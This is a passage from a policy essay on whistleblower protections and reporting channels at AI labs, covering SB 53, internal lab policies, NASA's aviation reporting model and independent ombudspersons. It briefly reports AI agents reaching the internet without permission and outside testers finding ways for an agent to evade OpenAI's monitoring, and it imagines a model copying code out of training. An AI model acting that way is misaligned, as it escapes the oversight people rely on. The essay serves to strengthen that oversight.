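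The evaluator could face retaliation from both her employer and the lab whose model she tests. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that Grassley's bill would not protect her from the lab, because the lab does not employ her. The bill does seem to protect her from her own employer, since its text does not require that the danger come from the company that pays her. Section 1102.5 is similar. But the lab could still refuse to let her organisation test its next model. A small evaluation group might fear this more than a lawsuit, and so might discourage her from reporting. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to an unreleased AI system under a written agreement, which would solve much of the problem.

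The researcher at another company is in the weakest legal position, because she has not seen the logs and a court may doubt that a friend's account gave her reasonable grounds. But her own employer may have little reason to punish her for reporting a competitor. Her friend is in more danger, because the lab may be able to work out who talked, and none of these laws clearly protects an employee for confiding in someone at a rival company. The researcher could therefore do more good by helping her friend make a report that the law does protect.

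### Must the danger be illegal?

LawAI and the signatories of the 2024 call for a right to warn argue that workers need protection for reporting serious dangers even when the company has broken no law. For example, a safety tester may find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the lab may decide to release it anyway.

A danger test is better for AI than an illegality test because the technology changes faster than the law, though a danger test is less predictable. Almost any disagreement about a product launch could become a claim about public safety, and an employee who expects to be fired for poor work could make such a claim to gain protection. Requiring the danger to be "specific" excludes many claims. A general belief that AI will end in disaster would probably not qualify, while logs from a particular test might. For decades, American law has protected federal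 employees who report substantial and specific dangers, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required these employees to wait for a catastrophe before speaking.

Grassley's bill adds the condition that someone has failed to respond appropriately. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete this condition because, they argue, workers would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The burden may be somewhat lighter than they suggest, because the bill also protects a worker who reasonably but mistakenly believes that the response was inadequate. The condition is hardest on someone who gives the first warning, when a warning is most useful, because the company has not yet had a chance to respond.

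### How sure must the worker be?

An employee who sincerely believes a wild rumour is acting in good faith, but the belief may not be reasonable. Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as one that a person with similar expertise would hold in the same circumstances. Even specialists can confuse the two tests. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin describes Grassley's bill as requiring good faith, but the bill's text requires a reasonable belief.

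A good-faith test protects more people, and they don't have to predict how a judge will assess their evidence. It also protects more mistaken reports, which can make investigators less willing to act, as happened in the experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues.

The reasonable belief standard is a sensible compromise for retaliation claims, but it will be difficult to apply to AI because experts disagree so much about the risks. A judge might hear one distinguished scientist call a fear obviously justified and another call it absurd. Employees can reduce this problem by reporting what they observed, such as an agent reaching the internet, and keeping their predictions separate. SB 53's lower standard for anonymous internal reports also makes sense, since a company can look into a weak report privately with little burden on anyone.

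### Secrets and public disclosure

Companies worry that a broad law would let employees give away valuable research, and LawAI takes this concern seriously. If the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a lab could hire a competitor's employee and obtain the competitor's secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. A public warning that described a dangerous capability in detail could also help someone reproduce it.

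Sending reports to a government office that can handle secrets securely would address much of this concern. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals secret test results to show that a lawful project is dangerous may not have that immunity, even where state law bars the lab from firing them. Congress could extend the immunity to confidential reports of serious danger without exposing secrets to competitors.

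Protection for going public is more contentious. Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect public disclosure if other channels have failed, if using them would be futile, or if the danger is imminent and serious. *AI Whistleblowing Law*, which two of the same people published that month, recommends against it because it would be unprecedented in the United States. The lack of precedent is a reason to expect opposition in Congress, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring had no obvious authority to turn to that could have stopped the test in time.

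### Whether to pay for reports

Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers rewards. A California proposal from February 2026 would pay people who report violations of the state's privacy laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Privacy Whistleblowers Would Get Awards Under California Bill* (2026). The state's privacy regulator supports the proposal because it hopes the payments will attract more senior and technically skilled informants.

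Rewards have encouraged reports of fraud, but the usual formula would achieve little here. At the SEC's rate of 10–30%, a share of the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 would be $100,000 to $300,000. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year. Grassley's bill contains no fines, so there would be nothing to share. For well-paid AI workers, protecting what they already have is probably more important than offering a reward.

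### What a new law is worth

SB 53's whistleblower section is less than a year old, and courts have had little time to settle what counts as a "specific and substantial danger" or how much safety work makes someone a covered employee. A lawyer therefore can't promise an employee how a judge will apply the law.

The section is useful even before courts settle these points. A company's lawyers face the same uncertainty, and they know the company may have to prove its reasons by clear and convincing evidence. This may make a manager hesitate to dismiss someone who has just sent a written warning. The right to a temporary order also matters, because winning back a job after years of litigation does little for someone who wanted to stop a test that week.

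If SB 53 covered the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in the autumn of 2026, any specific warnings they gave managers about catastrophic risk could count as protected reports. If the researchers showed that those warnings contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove its case about how they handled information. But conversations with METR would not count by themselves, because the law does not list outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports.

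A worker who wins a claim may still end up poorer. Gitau and colleagues report that equity makes up 44–57% of pay at Anthropic, and that courts have not settled whether back pay includes shares an employee has not yet earned. If a court counted only cash, double back pay for a year under Grassley's bill would be roughly $480,000 to $620,000, about one year's full pay. Foreign workers who lose their jobs can also lose the right to live in the United States, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill addresses this.

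Suppose an employee expects to lose $600,000 if the lab fires her for reporting, and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. Her expected loss from reporting is $300,000. If an untested law gives her a 50% chance of recovering half the money, her expected loss falls to $225,000. That reduction might persuade someone already close to reporting, but it would do much less for someone with a family to support and a visa that depends on the job.

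An employee can improve these odds before reporting. She can ask a lawyer which laws cover her, and Kodama and Chen note that many whistleblowing lawyers offer free consultations. She can then write a dated report that describes what she saw, how serious the harm could be and any commitment in the lab's framework that was broken. Sending it to someone on the law's list of recipients will give her a much stronger claim than raising the same concern in casual conversation.

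## Reporting channels and norms for AI researchers

An employee who has written a dated report still has to decide where to send it. A manager can stop a test the same afternoon, which no regulator can do, but reporting to the company first can lead to retaliation. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people inside AI labs. Its *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that people who had first reported internally made up 75% of the SEC's successful whistleblowers in 2021, but 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented.

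If both figures described the same group, people who reported inside the company first would have suffered retaliation about six times as often as people who went straight to the regulator. The groups are different, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. But it makes sense that reporting internally first would carry more risk, because an employer can't retaliate over a report it doesn't know about.

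### What happens to a report inside the labs

OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, since April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which took its present form on 12 January, treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. If someone reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, picks an investigator without a conflict of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days.

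OpenAI prefers staff to raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussion. If that doesn't work or they are uncomfortable doing it, they can give their name and report to the Compliance team, or use the Integrity Line, which lets them stay anonymous while Compliance asks follow-up questions. Compliance consults experts and may then take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (a committee that reviews the risks of new models) or the board's Safety and Security Committee, "as appropriate". It tells the reporter when the review is over, but OpenAI sets no deadline for this and does not regard the review as a formal investigation.

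Compliance can also close a concern on the grounds that the right people are already making the decision with enough information. It could easily have closed the concern of the two employees who emailed executives about weak monitoring, since the executives had read the emails and replied. It is reasonable for a compliance officer not to overrule engineers on a technical question. But an employee who thinks the right people have made a reckless decision needs a second opinion from someone with equal expertise, and OpenAI does not promise one.

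An intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies counts as misconduct. An employee who can point to one should report it as misconduct, because the deadlines will then apply and she will get a proper investigation.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives the board a more definite role. Under the July 2026 version, staff can report suspected breaches anonymously or by name. They can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the recipients must be a board member. The board hears about all reports quarterly, and promptly if a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk.

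This is better than the arrangement AIWI described in December 2025, when complaints about the officer went to Anthropic's president. But the officer still both approves decisions about developing and releasing models and receives complaints that those decisions broke the rules. The officer in December was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders.

Anthropic's channel also covers only breaches of the framework. Someone worried about a risk that the framework permits has to use another route in Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, such as a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. In March 2026 Anthropic announced a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who only have a suspicion and don't want to accuse anyone.

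Less is public about the other companies. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute surveyed them for its regular assessment of AI labs and published their answers in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The table combines those answers with the two published policies.

| | OpenAI, for AI safety concerns | Anthropic, for breaches of its framework | Google DeepMind, by its own account | xAI, by its own account |
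| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives it | Colleagues and managers first, then Compliance | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive | Several options, including an ethics officer and a board member | A manager, the legal department or human resources |
| Anonymous? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with no stated technical protection |
| When the board sees it | If Compliance thinks it appropriate | Quarterly, or promptly if serious and confirmed | No published schedule | No published schedule |
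| What the reporter is told | That the review has ended | No published timetable | Receipt within 7 days, an update within 30, the outcome within 90 | No set timetable |
| Are report counts published? | No | No | No | No |

xAI answered that its policy covered only violations of law, so an employee there who reported a lawful but dangerous test might get no protection from it. Meta did not answer that survey. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes how Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. A British member of parliament, Louise Haigh, said that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta replies that she signed the agreement voluntarily. An engineer at Meta who read about this might reasonably doubt any promise in an internal policy.

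### How far to trust the scores

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three earned similar scores for different reasons. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic had not yet published its policy, but it protected many more kinds of people, such as former staff and suppliers.

Some of the scores are doubtful. Google DeepMind said in the survey that it acknowledges reports within seven days, but the scorers gave it no points for this. OpenAI received full marks for protecting responsible disclosure to the media, although the note attached to its survey answer mentioned only government agencies. OpenAI's 2026 policy likewise protects reports to authorities everywhere but discusses going public only in an appendix for the European Union. The scores are useful as a list of things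 to look for, but I would put little weight on a difference of 0.1.

They are most convincing where every company scored zero. None offered an appeal to an independent reviewer, and none properly measured whether its channel worked.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the January policy the most comprehensive at any leading lab. OpenAI had at least partly met eight of the thirteen recommendations AIWI had sent it, though the company said it was already rewriting the policy when they arrived. The policy still had no appeal route, and it did not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates to people who report concerns or the quarterly reports to directors that California's SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide these in practice, but an employee deciding whether to use the hotline has no way to know.

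In July 2026 a panel of seven experts graded the companies' governance for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. These grades also cover how each company is structured, so they are only loosely about whistleblowing. But structure matters to anyone who reports a concern, because a report to a committee is much less useful if the people it criticises can ignore the committee. The index recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and it found no clear body at Google DeepMind that could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

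An easy improvement would be for companies to publish each year how many reports they received, how many were anonymous, how long they took to answer them and how many led to a change. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their company's policy, and a very low count would be further evidence of that. AIWI notes that Anthropic has informally given METR some information about how much staff use its channel, so at least one lab already collects some of this data.

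### How NASA learns about pilots' mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ridge. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

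The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying, set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which understood aviation and had no power to punish anyone, began receiving the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong, with contact details.
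2. At least two specialists read it. If the hazard is urgent, such as a misleading chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. The specialists may telephone the reporter to clear up anything they don't understand.
4. NASA removes the names and sends the identifying part of the form back to the reporter, with a date stamp, as proof that he or she reported.
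5. NASA puts many of the anonymous accounts into a public database, which airlines and researchers can search for patterns.

The date-stamped slip protects a pilot from a fine or suspension if the FAA later finds that he or she broke a rule, as long as the breach was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days and the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The finding still goes on the pilot's record. The immunity does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

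NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed who filed one. Nobody can say how many crashes the reports have prevented, because flying has become safer for many other reasons. Because reporting is voluntary, the database also cannot show how common a problem is. But it does let one airline learn from another's near miss, which would have been enough to warn the TWA crew.

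AI labs have plenty of near misses too. An engineer may give an agent too much access by mistake or dismiss an alert that turns out to matter. If the labs had shared a system like NASA's, engineers at Anthropic and Meta could have read in May 2026 that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without permission, then checked their own tests. The engineers who made the mistakes would have had a reason to report them, without having to accuse a boss.

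The aviation system would do much less for an employee who thinks her chief executive is about to release a dangerous model. Removing her name may not hide her identity if only six people know the test results. Immunity from a regulator doesn't help her if she has broken no rule and fears her employer. NASA also doesn't decide disputes; it points out hazards and relies on the airline or the FAA to want to fix them. They usually do, because nobody gains from a misleading chart. A lab may gain billions of dollars from an early release, and its leaders may sincerely believe that the employee is wrong. She needs someone who can establish the facts and make a decision that binds the leaders, or at least delays them.

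### Recipients who do not answer to management

An independent board could serve as a reporting channel. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) suggest that an ethics board could be a trusted contact for whistleblowers. It could take a case to the company's directors or advise the whistleblower on how to protect themselves. Because the board would belong to the company or have a contract with it, an employee could show it secrets that would be dangerous to show a journalist.

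The authors call the idea very promising but warn that it "could easily make things worse". An employee might trust the board and then find that it tells the executives everything or lacks the experience to help. Such a board may also have little power, as earlier ethics boards show. Axon, a policing technology company, announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board, and nine of the eleven members resigned. Their resignations drew attention to the plan, but a whistleblower who had gone to the board the week before would have lost most of the people handling her case.

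A single ombudsperson could act faster than a part-time board. Some companies already have an outside firm run their hotline, which helps keep reporters anonymous. But the firm usually only passes messages on, so the company's managers still decide what to do. An ombudsperson would be independent only if executives couldn't dismiss them or cut their budget. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board govern the internal channel and that executives and company lawyers stay out of it. Company lawyers have a duty to the company, which may conflict with what the reporter needs.

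The ombudsperson should also be able to pause a test briefly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published frameworks of twelve companies and found that very few had anyone who could effectively challenge management. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee but only 50% as a check on management, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. The pause should expire after 48 hours unless the board extends it, which should address most of the concern of any executives who object that an outsider with the power to stop work could ruin an expensive training run.

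Outside evaluators can find problems that staff have missed or are afraid to report. In October 2026, METR reported that two outside researchers with deep access had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. METR also reported that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) when the testing began.

Evaluators depend on the lab for access, though, and may soften their conclusions to keep it. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed included a promise to let outsiders publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's framework now requires outside reviewers of some risk reports to have no financial interest in the company. It also lets them publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. METR (2026) reviewed part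 of an Anthropic risk report and published both its original review and an update, with an appendix explaining the changes. Readers can therefore check whether conversations with the company changed METR's mind, and about what.

An evaluator is still a poor substitute for a reporting channel. It has agreed to study a particular question, and an employee who brings it a different concern may be breaking her confidentiality agreement. Employees will probably also be warier of raising concerns with evaluators after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak.

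### A government office, and advice before reporting

Beri and Baker propose a government whistleblower office for the whole AI industry. It would investigate tips, protect informants and pay them when their tips lead to penalties. They want it to accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and to have enough staff to read them properly. They also suggest special visas for foreign informants. The reward should always be smaller than the penalty, because otherwise a lab and an employee could agree to break the law, collect the reward and split the profit.

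Such an office could hear from employees of every lab and would have no commercial interest in launching a product. But Beri and Baker designed it mainly to catch companies that break AI rules, so Congress would have to extend the office's remit to serious dangers that involve no violation. An administration that regards warnings about AI as a hoax might also weaken the office by appointing a director who ignores them. A fixed term for the director and a duty to report to Congress would make this harder.

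The cheapest part of the proposal, a body that advises people before they report, may also be the most useful. It would help them judge whether they have reasonable cause to believe that a company has broken a rule. Beri and Baker had the impression that many whistleblowers were too distressed to make good decisions. Someone in that state could benefit greatly from an hour with an adviser who has seen twenty similar cases.

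AIWI advises people to see a lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even inside the company. One reason is a Supreme Court ruling that the main federal law protecting financial whistleblowers does not cover people who report only to their employer. But a lawyer usually can't judge whether an odd result in a log is dangerous. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets people anonymously ask independent experts, whom they help choose, a technical question without revealing confidential information. A very specific question may identify the lab, but an expert who sees only a general description may give a vague answer. Even a vague answer can be enough for someone to learn that their fear is a common misunderstanding or that they should call a lawyer right away.

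### Hearing about reckless work at another lab

Suppose a researcher at one lab hears over dinner that a friend's team at another lab is letting an AI system train its successor with almost no human review. The friend asks her not to repeat it. She has no manager or hotline to tell. OpenAI's policy covers its own personnel, including contractors, and Anthropic's covers its staff and seems to extend to some research partners. Anthropic says it keeps open channels with other researchers for informal reports, but it names no recipient for complaints about the company's conduct. Her own employer is a rival and might use the information or pass it to a journalist.

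She is in much the same position as Matthew Porteus after his meeting with He Jiankui. She has one conversation to go on, and the other person may have left out a safeguard or exaggerated the danger. She might be the only outsider who knows about the research, or one of thirty.

A shared recipient that took reports about any lab could put such fragments together, which no reporter could do alone because each has heard only one account. Suppose the recipient starts by giving a rumour of this kind a 5% chance of describing something truly reckless, and each independent account triples the odds. One account raises the chance to about 14%, two to 32% and three to 59%. If all three people heard the rumour from the same friend, the chance should stay near 14%, so the recipient has to ask every reporter how they know.

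The recipient could be a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute, or a nonprofit that the labs agree to cooperate with. It would need the authority to ask a lab questions and get truthful answers. A law could provide this, or the labs could sign a contract promising a written answer within, say, three working days. A lab that refused to sign could ignore the questions. A recipient in London or Washington would also have little power over a lab in Hangzhou, but it could pass what it knew to the authorities in the lab's country. International bodies have proposed the same for reports of germline editing.

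The more expensive or harmful a response to a warning would be, the more evidence should be needed to justify it. Suppose a two-day pause would cost a lab $4 million and the accident it might prevent would do $1 billion of damage. The pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.4% chance of preventing the accident. Cancelling a $400 million training run would need more than a 40% chance of preventing the same accident. Asking a confidential question costs almost nothing, so one credible account should be enough to justify it. Publicity can ruin an innocent team's reputation, so it should come only after the lab has had a chance to answer, unless the danger is immediate.

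Some systems for reporting other kinds of misconduct hold a complaint until a second person names the same offender. This reassures people who are afraid to be the first to report. It would be a bad rule for AI, because a dangerous run may finish before anyone else comes forward. The recipient could still let reporters choose to have less urgent concerns held this way.

A single office that stored details of every lab's most advanced work would also be an attractive target for spies, so it should hold as little as possible. Its investigators could read logs at the lab and take away only their conclusions, and they should never accept model weights.

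The reporter also needs a reply. A reporter who hears nothing from an official recipient could take the silence for good news, as Porteus did. Because she works for a rival, a full explanation would give her information she has no right to, but the recipient could tell her that it had received the report, whether it had asked the lab about it, and whether it had closed the matter or passed it to an authority. If it closed the matter for lack of evidence, it should say so, since she may know someone who has more.

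### What a researcher can do without a new institution

No such recipient exists yet, but people can get some of its advantages by changing a few habits. The simplest is to ask, "Who else have you told?" A truthful answer from He Jiankui would have let Porteus call Stephen Quake and learn that the plan was more than a year old. Even if the person refuses to answer or lies, they may realize that the listener might compare notes with others, which could make them more careful.

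A colleague who objects should also put the objection in writing. An email the same evening could read: "You told me today that you plan to run this without monitoring. I think it is dangerous, and I'd like to know by Friday whether you have changed the plan." This prevents either side from mistaking silence for agreement. It also makes a vague rebuke more precise and creates a record that investigators can use later. But a written objection can sound like a threat and end the conversation, so it is often better to talk first and then write down what both people said.

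Teams can agree in advance when they will stop a test or tell someone senior. Before a test of hacking skills, for example, they could write a rule that if an agent reaches the internet without permission, the engineer on duty will stop the test and call the head of security within an hour. With such a rule, OpenAI's on-call staff would not have had to judge whether the alert of 27 June was serious enough to stop the test. People are also more honest about what should count as an emergency before they have spent three weeks on a test. A rule will sometimes stop a harmless test, and the team can then revise the rule.

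Confidentiality is harder, because researchers need to talk freely about unfinished ideas. Someone asked to keep a secret can answer, "I'll keep your ideas private, but not if I come to think that people could be seriously hurt." Doctors and therapists work with a similar exception. Setting this condition before hearing the secret is much fairer than breaking a promise afterwards. A person with something to hide will tell fewer people as a result, but a confidant who can never act on what he hears can only use persuasion, which did not stop He Jiankui.

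These habits work best when they are common. A researcher who is alone in putting conditions on every secret may seem self-important and stop getting social invitations. If a conference or professional society recommended the same wording to everyone, she could use it without implying that she distrusted the other person. Senior researchers should adopt these habits first because they have the least to lose.

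### Leaks, false alarms and less candour

More reporting channels would lead to some leaks, which will worry labs, but that risk should be compared with what employees do now. In November 2026, more than two dozen people took their fears about unreleased models to Axios. Many of them might have preferred a recipient that could keep secrets and act on their warnings. OpenAI still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets, apart from legally protected disclosures, and that rule is easier to defend if staff have another way to report concerns.

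False alarms would be common. If a lab received 100 mistaken reports a year and each took an investigator three days, it would need one or two extra staff, a small expense for a company that spends billions on computing. The harm to a wrongly accused researcher is more serious. Investigators should keep her name confidential, hear her side early and, if they clear her, tell everyone they questioned. They should also expect most reports to be wrong and, as NASA does with pilots, avoid treating the people who send them as troublemakers.

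A rival could file a false report to slow a competitor down or to find out what it is working on. Reporters should therefore have to tell the recipient who employs them, even if nobody else learns it. The recipient should never pass one lab's answers to another, and it could refuse further reports from anyone who knowingly lied. The target of a malicious report would then usually lose a few hours answering questions. A company willing to risk its reputation to cause that delay could probably do more damage in other ways.

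The worry about candour is the strongest of these objections. Joshua Achiam feared in 2024 that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings, and an engineer who expects a colleague to report every careless remark will say less. This is a good reason to limit reports to actions, such as switching off a safeguard or ignoring a stopping rule. Staff should be free to propose bad ideas, argue for a risky launch and change their minds without anyone writing to an ombudsperson. Some candour will still be lost, so a lab should ask safety staff each year whether colleagues have begun to leave them out.

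### One concern from first doubt to decision

An engineer at a lab with a well-designed reporting channel might notice on Monday morning that a training run has been going since Saturday with its monitoring switched off. This would break the commitment in the lab's framework to monitor every run of this size.

She first asks the run's leader, who tells her the monitor was slowing everything down and the run will finish on Friday anyway. She asks who else knows. He names two people, and she calls both. Neither had told anyone. One had assumed the security team had agreed to it, and the other had been wondering whether to mention it.

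By noon she has written half a page recording the time the monitoring stopped, the sentence in the framework, and what the leader told her. In a separate paragraph she explains her fear that the model could copy code out of the training environment unnoticed. She sends it to her manager, who thinks she is probably right but does not want to delay the run. She then spends half an hour with a lawyer, who confirms that she is reporting a possible violation of SB 53 and tells her to keep to what she saw.

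At three o'clock she sends the note to the lab's ombudsperson, giving her name because only a few people could have written it. He replies within an hour. He only has to decide whether a safeguard that the lab promised is missing, not whether the model is dangerous. He checks the logs and confirms within ten minutes that the safeguard is missing. He pauses the run for 48 hours and tells the board's safety committee the same evening.

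On Tuesday the ombudsperson hears the leader's side. The leader argues that the model has no internet access, so it could not have gone anywhere. This is a good point, and the ombudsperson asks two engineers from another team to check it. They find that the model has no route to the internet but can write to an internal code store that other systems use. They see no sign that it has done so.

On Wednesday morning the committee decides that the run may resume from Saturday's last monitored save, with the monitor on. The lab loses about four days of computing. The engineer and the leader both receive the decision and the reasons in writing, and either can ask an outside reviewer to reconsider it. The ombudsperson will check after one month and again after six that nobody has moved her to worse work. He also sends the other labs an anonymous account of the mistake, in case someone there is about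 to switch off a slow monitor for the weekend.
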